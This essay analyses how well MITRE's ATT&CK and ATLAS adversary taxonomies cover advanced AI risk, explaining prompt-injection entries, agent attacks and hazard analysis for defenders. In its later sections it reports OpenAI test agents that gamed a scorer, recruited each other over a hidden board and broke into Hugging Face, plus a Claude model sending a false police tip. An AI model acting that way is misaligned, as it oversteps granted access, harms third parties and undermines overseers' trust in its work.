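# Limits of ATT&CK-style adversary taxonomies for reasoning about advanced AI risk

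## What are ATT&CK and ATLAS, and what do they assume?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has published it since 2015. Security teams use it as a common language, so reports on break-ins often list the intruders' methods by ATT&CK number. MITRE ATLAS is a newer catalogue in the same format that covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or hiding hostile instructions in the text it reads. Both are adversary taxonomies, meaning they sort what attackers do by purpose and method.

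The format is appealing for work on advanced AI, where the danger may also come from a new capability, an accident or the AI system's own conduct. Whether it can cover those dangers depends on its assumptions, many of which come from how MITRE built it.

### Origins and uses of ATT&CK

ATT&CK started as an aid for security exercises. Its design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), traces it to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a live part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers there while another tried to detect them from monitoring data, assuming the intruder had already got in. MITRE judged the exercises mainly by how well the defenders detected documented behaviour, so both teams needed a list of that behaviour. The first list, from September 2013, dealt mostly with Windows. The public version of May 2015 had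 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE later added other operating systems, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. By October 2026, the part for enterprise networks alone had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose at one stage, a technique is a general method of achieving it, and a procedure is one concrete use of a technique by a particular attacker or tool. For an intruder who wants passwords, the tactic is Credential Access. One technique under it is OS Credential Dumping, or copying stored login secrets out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques is reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Strom and colleagues give an example of a procedure in which the hacking group APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into that process and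 scrape the secrets out. A procedure can involve several techniques, as this one does.

ATT&CK assigns an action to a tactic according to the attacker's goal. The design paper classes deleting files to avoid detection as Defense Evasion. Deleting files to do damage falls under a different tactic, Impact, although the commands might be identical. Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay fairly static because attackers' goals rarely change, but MITRE does revise them. It added Impact only in 2019, after a run of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks, and the April edition of its *Updates* (2026) records that Defense Evasion was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

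Defenders use this information in several ways. They rehearse a particular group's known methods against their own network, which they call adversary emulation. They write detection rules that look for behaviour rather than one known malicious file or address. They also go through the matrix, a chart of techniques grouped by tactic, and mark which ones they can detect or stop. They can then decide where to spend money based on the unmarked techniques, and buyers can compare security products in the same way.

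ATT&CK's level of detail makes these uses possible. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between broad models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which describes the stages of an attack, and databases of individual software flaws. A stage is too coarse to connect to a particular sensor or setting. Individual flaws are too numerous, and a flaw on its own reveals little about why an attacker would use it.

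### What may enter the catalogue

MITRE adds techniques to ATT&CK based on evidence that attackers have used them. Most of this evidence comes from public reports of incidents, chiefly those involving "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, patient and often state-backed. Strom and colleagues argue that relying on incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that are unlikely to be encountered because they are too difficult or offer attackers too little benefit.

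The rule is looser in practice. The curators also accept techniques that attackers are probably using but no one has reported. They may even accept published research by red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, when no real attacker is known to have used the method. In those cases they judge how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it. The paper gives sensible reasons for this latitude: most incidents never become public, attackers have been known to adopt published research, and there were far fewer reports about Linux and Mac systems than about Windows.

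The curators also decide whether a new behaviour deserves its own entry, and Strom and colleagues give two examples. Process injection, which hides hostile code inside a legitimate running program, got its own entry because many groups used it and its core behaviour was distinct. SQL injection, which sends database commands through a badly secured web page, is also common but did not get one, because the curators treated it as one way of exploiting a public-facing application. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of ways to attack something.

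Near the end of the paper, in a passage directly relevant to AI, Strom and colleagues discuss fields with little or no information about real attackers, and give building automation as a possible example. A catalogue for such a field might have to rely heavily on theory and red-team work. They consider that a valid use of the method, but would not call the result an ATT&CK model.

### ATLAS and its entry for prompt injection

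ATLAS applied the format to a similar field. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, dates the collection to October 2020, seven months after MITRE revised the design paper. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) says ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK and draws on both real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups.

The case studies are labeled as exercises or incidents. In the first two, both exercises, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded machine-learning detectors for malicious network traffic and for the web domains that botnets generate. In the third, an incident, analysts at McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had used a mutation tool to turn a single file into many variants, which were then uploaded to the virus-sharing platform VirusTotal. Since September 2025, each technique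 has also had a maturity level (feasible, demonstrated or realized) based on the evidence for it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in ATLAS are linked to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI: gaining some form of access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

The entry for prompt injection, AML.T0051, is an example of the format. A large language model (LLM) receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. According to MITRE, an attacker may craft prompts that make the model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions and follow the attacker's. The entry has three sub-techniques. In the direct form, the attacker types the prompt as a user. In the indirect form, the model reads the prompt from another source, such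 as a website or a database, during normal work. In the triggered form, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment activates the prompt. The usual target of the triggered form is an AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and other software. The July 2026 version of ATLAS rates the direct form as realized and the other two as demonstrated.

MITRE files the technique under the tactic Execution, which it defines as running malicious code embedded in AI artefacts or software. The classification works by analogy, since a hostile sentence in an email is not code in the ordinary sense, but the model may follow it as an instruction much as a computer runs a program. The description also mentions gaining a first foothold and bypassing defences, which are separate tactics in ATLAS, but MITRE assigns the entry only to Execution.

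The mitigations are a mixture of old and new:

- controlling who can reach the model, and logging what goes in and out
- guardrails that screen out harmful inputs, and guidelines that tell the model to refuse unsafe ones
- alignment training that steers the model away from unsafe prompts and responses
- checks on the data that passes between an agent and its tools
- red-team exercises that plant test instructions in documents, websites and images

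MITRE gives a short rationale for each mitigation, usually that it "can" prevent or detect something, but doesn't estimate how often it does. Some relevant protections are listed under other entries. The entry on tool invocation, for example, includes restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted text has entered its context and having a person approve the agent's actions. A defender who reads only AML.T0051 will miss both.

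One linked case study, dated February 2026, is labelled an exercise. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that instructions embedded in a web page could give them command and control of the agent OpenClaw. The site lists the case under direct injection although its own summary calls the injection indirect, so even a clean demonstration can be hard to classify. Defenders can rehearse such attacks as they would a network intrusion. MITRE (2026) reports that its first playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

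### Why the format works against human attackers

A catalogue of past methods is useful only if attackers repeat themselves, and they largely do. Strom and colleagues note that many groups use the same techniques, and so advise against identifying a group by its techniques alone. This overlap helps defenders, because one well-placed detection can work against several groups.

The usual explanation for the repetition is that techniques are hard to replace. An attacker can change an internet address or recompile a malicious file in minutes, but a new way of stealing credentials requires new tools, fresh testing and retraining for whoever runs the operation, and it may still fail when used. This explanation is a plausible inference, since the design paper documents the sharing of techniques but does not measure how hard they are to change. Techniques are also much more stable than procedures,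 which Strom and colleagues say vary so much that defenders often cannot know them all in advance.

The other advantage is the shared vocabulary. Security companies often track the same intruders under different names and draw the boundaries between groups differently. If two companies record the same technique number, a third party can still compare the incidents. AI security badly needs a shared vocabulary. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available sources in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They found that contributors fill in the optional classification fields of the AI Incident Database inconsistently. The database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. They treat ATLAS as the main source on attackers' methods, to be used with collections of weaknesses and harmful events, and judge it better suited to operational use than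 several general frameworks for AI security.

Some AI problems fit the format well because an attacker takes steps towards a goal and a defender can try to interrupt them. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data at an identifiable place, and defenders can track where the data came from and clean it. Model theft is similar to other data theft, except that a thief can also copy a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. Logs of those queries may reveal the theft. Prompt injection also fits, as does fooling a classifier with altered inputs. MITRE cites losses of over $77 million from one such attack, on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority.

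### Three assumptions

The following assumptions, which MITRE does not state as premises, are an interpretation based on the admission rule, the wording of the entries and how people use the matrix.

1. *Recorded behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour.* This is the point of admitting techniques by empirical use. Red-team research widens the record to include things that have worked in a test, but someone must still have thought of a method and tried it before it can become an entry. Where attackers reuse methods, that is a reasonable bet.

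2. *A hostile party acts, and the AI system is its target or its tool.* All sixteen tactic definitions in ATLAS open with the words "The adversary is". Even a model's own errors come in by way of an attacker. LLMs sometimes invent the names of software packages that do not exist, and ATLAS covers this through techniques in which an adversary looks for such names and then publishes something malicious under them. Alignment appears as a mitigation, a way to make models resist other people's malicious requests. ATT&CK supplies the case of AI as a tool, since its October 2026 release added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, includes a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, and an event like that needs no adversary at all.

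3. *Covering a technique means being protected against it.* Coverage is the share of listed techniques for which a defender has at least one detection, control or test. MITRE itself rejects this assumption. Strom and colleagues call full coverage unrealistic and warn against treating the matrix as a checklist. They point out that a defender who watches for ipconfig, a common Windows command for inspecting network settings, will miss an intruder who gets the same details through PowerShell. Yet they also recommend the matrix for finding gaps and comparing products, and both uses invite people to count techniques. A coloured cell on the chart means that some defence exists, and a manager with a budget to settle can easily read it as safety.

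## Can a catalogue of recorded attacks keep up with new AI systems?

The first assumption was that recorded behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour. Even if attackers repeat themselves, a catalogue only helps with methods it already lists, and adding a new one takes time. Someone has to notice an attack, disclose it and write it up, and then MITRE has to include it in a release.

### From an attack to an entry

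Attacks on AI systems are hard to notice because a hostile request can look like ordinary use. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, avoided this problem by putting four decoy servers on the internet that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact the decoys, so all their traffic was suspect. In 84 days, from June to September 2026, they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most of this was automated scanning to find out which models were available, but it also included prompt injection and attempts to make the model use tools as an agent would. The decoys gave scripted replies and had no language model behind them, so they could record an attempted prompt injection but not whether it would have worked, or what the attacker would have done next with a real agent's email account.

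Strom and colleagues acknowledge that reporting in ATT&CK is biased towards published incidents and towards Windows, and records of AI attacks probably have similar biases. Attacks on exposed model servers are likely to be over-represented because anyone can scan those servers. An injection against an agent inside a bank leaves traces mostly in the bank's own logs, so disclosure depends on the bank, which has little reason to publish them.

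What a catalogue covers also depends on who contributes to it. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen organisations for contributing to the latest phase of ATLAS. They include Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can see how people misuse their models. MITRE does use what such companies publish. For example, its entry on services that resell access to AI models cites a report by Anthropic.

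The last delay is the wait for a release. The main ATT&CK releases come out every April and October, and according to MITRE's *Version History* the small ones in between don't typically add new content. An attack written up in May may therefore not be added until October. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter, so it has largely removed this delay. They also describe a first "Rapid Response Report", a format for analysing major AI incidents soon after they happen. Neither change helps with attacks that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

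Deepfake fraud illustrates how long it can take for a specific kind of attack to get its own catalogue entry. In early 2024, criminals used a faked video call to take a reported $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. MITRE's ATLAS entry for deepfake-assisted phishing, which cites the case, dates from April 2026, about two years later. ATLAS already had entries for phishing in general, from October 2023, and for generating deepfakes, from October 2025, but not for the two combined.

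### Entries that do not need an incident

MITRE mainly addresses the delay by allowing techniques into ATLAS before they have been used in a real attack. Each technique's maturity level shows what kind of evidence supports it. As MITRE defines the levels, a *feasible* technique has worked in a research or academic setting, a *demonstrated* technique has been effective in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and a *realized* technique has been used by an attacker in a real incident.

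In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 37 of the 76 techniques numbered up to AML.T0089 are realized, 35 are demonstrated and 4 are feasible. If MITRE admitted only techniques that real attackers had used, just over half of the 76 would be missing. These figures exclude sub-techniques and higher-numbered techniques, the latter of which are mostly newer and may divide differently.

ATLAS's rules allow techniques "shown only in research", but the lowest level of evidence is almost empty. In practice, nearly all entries rest on at least a realistic demonstration, and laboratory results seldom get a technique of their own.

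The maturity labels can also lag behind the evidence. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as feasible, the level for academic results, although its own description of the technique cites the Arup case and several other reported frauds. The ATLAS website now lets users filter the matrix by maturity, so a security team that chose to see only realized techniques would miss a method that has reportedly cost one company $25 million.

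### AI agents as a test

Agents are a good test of whether the catalogue keeps up because they are new and have a lot of access. MITRE notes that they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable targets.

ATLAS has grown since agents became common, but the published figures are hard to compare. MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for November 2025. Some of that increase may reflect a difference in counting, because the July 2026 data file still has at least 73 techniques dated September 2025 or earlier, so the figure of 66 was probably too low. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques for the phase of work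 that ended in April 2026. That last figure counts techniques and sub-techniques together, so it can't be added to the 84. The July 2026 release still has 16 tactics.

The September 2025 release added the first large group of agent entries, with seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and had already published its own matrix of attacks on them, based on its research and other published work. One new entry is poisoning an agent's memory so that a hostile instruction carries over into later conversations. Another is changing the configuration file that several agents share. A third is getting an agent to send data out through its own tools, for instance by email.

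As of July 2026, MITRE rated only one of the fifteen as realized, the one about sending data out through tools. It still rated the other fourteen as demonstrated. If those ratings are up to date, the catalogue was ahead of the known attacks on agents by ten months or more, contrary to the complaint about delay. Researchers had attacked agents before anyone reported criminals doing so. Zenity benefits commercially from a long list of threats to agents, but that doesn't make the demonstrations wrong.

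Some older entries have also held up well. In October 2023 MITRE added a technique called LLM Plugin Compromise, which covered misuse of the add-ons that connected early chatbots to other services. In 2025 it renamed the technique AI Agent Tool Invocation. The product had changed, but the basic method was still to get a model to misuse whatever it is connected to. This is fairly good evidence for the first assumption, at least for techniques described in general terms.

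More agent techniques followed in the first update of 2026. Zenity lists five to which it contributed, including one for using an agent's tools to steal credentials and another for using them to destroy data. A third, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages built to lure an AI browser into clicking a link or copying malicious code. Zenity calls this a new class of attack, although it overlaps with MITRE's existing entry for agents that pick up hostile instructions from a website. A fourth grew out of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, so its traffic blended in with legitimate use of AI. MITRE wrote up the malware as a case study, which led to a more general technique for abusing such services.

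MITRE has also tried to work faster when a particular agent attracts attention. In February 2026 it published an investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that HiddenLayer's researchers took over with instructions in a web page. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the observed behaviour to ATLAS, worked out the sequence of steps in each attack, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one chokepoint can stop several different attacks. The claim to have found the "likeliest" techniques needs more caution. Sundar calls the cases incidents, but the HiddenLayer one was an exercise, and researchers choose methods that make a clear demonstration, so how often a method appears in such cases is weak evidence of how often criminals will use it.

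ATT&CK has moved more slowly on attackers who use AI. MITRE's summary of the April 2026 release doesn't list AI among the biggest changes. AI became prominent only in the October release, for which MITRE mentions "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and the AI-assisted breach in Mexico. These attackers could become a bigger problem for the first assumption than agents are. If AI makes new methods easy to develop and test, attackers have less reason to stick to what they know. One campaign entry can't show whether this is happening. A better measure would be how often new techniques replace old ones across many campaigns.

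### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

One objection to ATLAS, from March 2026, is that it can't describe an attack that spreads between agents because it leaves out two tactics, lateral movement and command and control. Lateral movement is how an intruder gets from one system to the next, and command and control is how they direct the systems they have taken over.

The objection that ATLAS lacks Command and Control and Lateral Movement was already out of date. In MITRE's data file, Command and Control dates from April 2024 and Lateral Movement from October 2025, so the objection would have been half right in September 2025. Elzer and colleagues list both among the sixteen ATLAS tactics in their September 2026 paper. They call another tactic "AI Attack Adaptation" where the July file has "AI Attack Staging", so MITRE may have renamed it since.

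MITRE also lists a technique that covers spreading directly, LLM Prompt Self-Replication, which it added in March 2025 and rates as demonstrated. An attacker writes a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its output, and any other model that reads the output may then do the same. A related entry covers shared conversations, such as a Slack channel where an agent works with several people. One malicious message there can affect how the agent later treats the other people.

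A narrower version of the objection still holds. Suppose a company has one agent that summarizes incoming email in a ticket system and another that reads the tickets and changes code. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. The first agent copies them into a ticket, and the second follows them. ATLAS has an entry for each of these steps, but the matrix doesn't show that the second agent trusts text written by the first, and the attack depends on that trust. The trust comes from how the company connected its agents, so no general list of techniques could contain it.

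The same example shows why the word "movement" may mislead. An intruder in an ordinary network often moves by logging in to another machine with stolen credentials, and defenders can watch for unusual logins. Here the second agent reads a ticket, as it does all day, so there is no login to detect. MITRE's definition of Lateral Movement focuses on an adversary gaining control of further systems, such as model registries and training pipelines, and a defender who looked only for that could miss the ticket.

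Diagrams like the ones MITRE drew for OpenClaw help with this because they show how one step leads to another. But they reconstruct attacks that someone has already carried out. The company would have to start from its own system to find the dangerous link before an attack.

### Starting from what is possible

However quickly ATLAS is updated, researchers can demonstrate an attack on a realistic system only once such a system exists. ATLAS can therefore record attacks before criminals use them, as it seems to have done with agents, but not before developers build the kind of system being attacked. Other methods, which start from what an attacker could do or what a system must never do, can be applied to a design that nobody has built yet.

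*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for comment in November 2026, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An analyst can combine these categories to describe attacks that nobody has recorded. For example, the analyst can ask what an attacker could achieve by adding text to a model's training data without having access to the finished model. If a developer plans to give an agent a permanent memory, the analyst can ask the same about anyone able to write to that memory, months before there is a product to test.

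ATLAS already does a little of this by dividing the crafting of adversarial inputs partly by how much access the attacker has. An attacker with the whole model can work out the most effective input directly, while one who can only send queries has to experiment and will usually need more attempts for a weaker result. Attackers can also develop the input on a similar model and hope it works on the real one.

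A scheme that classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge cannot by itself show which combinations a real attacker would use, since some may be possible but too expensive or pointless. Strom and colleagues gave this reason for preferring techniques from real incidents. A security team with a limited budget would find it hard to set priorities from such a scheme without adding incident data. The scheme also begins with an attacker, as ATLAS does.

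Hazard analysis doesn't need a catalogue of recorded attacks. A common method in safety engineering is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed for complex systems such as aircraft. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable, then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

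Zenity describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI browser to research suppliers. The browser reads a page with hidden instructions, downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. In ATLAS this is a prompt injection followed by the misuse of a tool. An STPA analyst would instead start with the command to run the tool and note that it is dangerous whenever nobody has checked the file. Hidden instructions could lead the agent to issue that command, but it might also misread a legitimate document or rely on a manager's approval of a different file. Checking the file before the tool runs would help in all of these cases, and the analyst could recommend this before anyone had attacked such a browser.

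STPA relies on even less evidence than the NIST draft does. It doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and the list of scenarios can become very long. It also depends on analysts diagramming the system correctly, which is difficult when an agent can find uses for its tools that its developers didn't think of. Red teams can partly compensate by testing the most worrying scenarios on a prototype. If a scenario works and an attacker could cause it, the test provides the kind of evidence that ATLAS accepts for a demonstrated technique. A failure with no attacker, such as the agent misreading an honest document, would still have no place in ATLAS, however often tests reproduced it.

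## What happens when the AI system itself is the one acting?

The second assumption was that the attacker is a hostile party and the AI system is its target or tool. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers, while OpenAI was testing them. No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion had no human attacker.

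### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. To see the full extent of its models' abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that usually keep them from dangerous hacking work. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

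*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. The three researchers, who work for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

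At first, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an "agentic attacker" and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model without any. Both guesses suggest a person who had set out to attack, which was a natural suspicion. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

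ATT&CK describes the intrusion itself quite well. An analyst could classify the agents' actions under at least eleven of its fifteen tactics: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. The security vendor Elastic calls the path "familiar" and matches each stage to detection rules it already sells. The fit makes sense because an agent that needs a password has the same immediate purpose as a thief who needs one, whether or not anyone directed the agent to steal it.

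Impact, the tactic for deliberate damage, is harder to apply. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from agents knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were trying to disable it, so the outage has no obvious place in the matrix.

### What the tactics leave out

A list of tactics also doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. One cause was that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

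The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message board to May, when an agent couldn't reach a protein database file that its training task depended on. The agent left a note asking whether any other agent had the file.

Another cause was the agents' effort to score well on the test. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had found a shortcut to the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check and the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

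The agents also recruited one another. The July board began with a request for help from an agent stuck on an impossible task. A second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tests but might help other agents. After the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it.

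Some of the agents' behaviour looks like peer pressure. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A few agents refused to take part. During the break-in, one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

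ATLAS has an entry for prompts that spread from model to model, but it assumes that an attacker wrote the first one. Here the first message came from an agent that was stuck.

### Why the motive matters

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from traces on its own systems and logs from an outside machine the agents had used, and concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

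The investigators' figures come from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are uncertain because the classifying was done by an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attackers. The investigators had no time to check its work carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. In its own account, OpenAI puts more emphasis on looking up solutions, which it calls "a primary driver". But most of the agents already had the correct flag, which makes it more believable that they were after something other than solutions.

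The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they are looking for solutions, the test's owners can store the solutions more securely, but that wouldn't stop agents that are trying to find out how the scorer works. OpenAI could have ended that search by telling the agents that only the flag counted, but the agents would then have submitted the shortcut answers and spoiled the test. A better fix would be not to penalise an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For the recruitment problem, it is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

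By then OpenAI had tried treating the agents' behaviour as a security problem alone. After the July outage, its security team closed the hole the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped an earlier message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to communicate and set up a new board. Defenders block a technique in the hope of delaying the attacker, and here the delay was about a day. OpenAI says the leaders of the response hadn't yet understood the significance of the agents' communication. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to communicate this way during training.

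ATT&CK leaves out attackers' motives. This omission matters more for AI systems than for human criminals, because an AI developer chooses a model's training, tasks and instructions, whereas a bank can't change why a gang wants money. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary users get. This result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most at stake, but even a much smaller reduction would be worth having.

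Deterrence is different as well. Schneier on Security asks why the US isn't charging OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. A prosecution might make developers more careful, but it would not deter an agent directly.

### Harm without a break-in

Other cases involve no intrusion. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The site is meant to receive messages from strangers, so the only thing wrong with this one was that it was false, and a defender has no break-in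 or stolen password to look for.

The same false tip could have been an attack, an accident or misalignment:

- In an *attack*, a person would have tricked or told Claude to send it.
- In an *accident*, Claude might have mistaken the live site for a mock-up while otherwise doing as it was asked.
- In a case of *misalignment*, Claude might have recognised that the site was real and sent the tip anyway to complete its task, against Anthropic's intentions.

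Accidents and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and one event can involve both. At Hugging Face, the impossible tasks were an accident and the agents' response to them was misalignment. The lasting remedies differ by cause. Screening out hostile instructions helps against an attack, separating test sites more clearly from real ones helps against an accident, and misalignment calls for changes in training. As an immediate response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which works whatever the cause but makes the tests less realistic.

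An AI system can also cause harm using only actions it is allowed to take. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that authorised actions can be harmful in combination even if no single one is. Suppose a company's purchasing agent is allowed to read suppliers' bids and email suppliers. To get a lower price, it emails one supplier a rival's confidential bid. A detector that checks one step at a time would find nothing unusual, because reading bids and sending email are both part of the agent's job. ATLAS covers data sent out through an agent's tools, but only when an adversary makes the agent send it. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May are a real, milder example. The agents used access that OpenAI had given them for installing software and didn't need to exploit any vulnerability.

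The first version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) gives a rough idea of how much a catalogue of human adversaries excludes. It collects 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and classifies them by cause. It attributes 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else. It classes 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. A human adversary acts on purpose, so at most 34% of the entries clearly qualify, and fewer if some of the human-caused ones are mistakes.

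These percentages count descriptions of risks, not incidents, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. A risk that many frameworks mention can also be counted many times. But the percentages show that much of what worries people about AI would have no place in a catalogue that requires a human attacker.

### Insiders and rogue agents

One way to include these cases is to borrow the concept of insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that the US government's definition already covers people who use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition therefore doesn't require malicious intent, and an employee who discloses a file by mistake counts. The memo argues that AI models now meet both parts of the definition, since government agencies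 give them access to sensitive systems and they can take harmful actions that nobody intended. If a model sent secret material to a journalist, that would be a leak, or what security officials call a spill if it did so by mistake.

They find that most insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person and so don't cover AI models. They recommend testing models under the conditions they will work in, monitoring them continuously, and setting rules for when a model loses its access. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use.

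The concept fits the purchasing agent and the first half of the July case. OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI, where they had legitimate access, and outsiders at Hugging Face. But Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. An agency can interview an employee who seems to be heading for trouble, and the threat of prison deters some employees, but neither measure works the same way on a model. A flaw in a model may also appear in every copy, whereas a disloyal employee is usually one person. But a developer can retrain a model or test it a thousand times, which no employer can do with its staff.

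Others keep the idea of an adversary and treat the AI system as one. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Threat modelling for AI "self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, a conflict of interest they disclose. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (July 2026) includes a taxonomy of rogue AI behaviour based on ATT&CK. The advantage of this approach is that a barrier can work even if nobody knows the system's motive. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whether the agents wanted solutions, scoring rules or something else.

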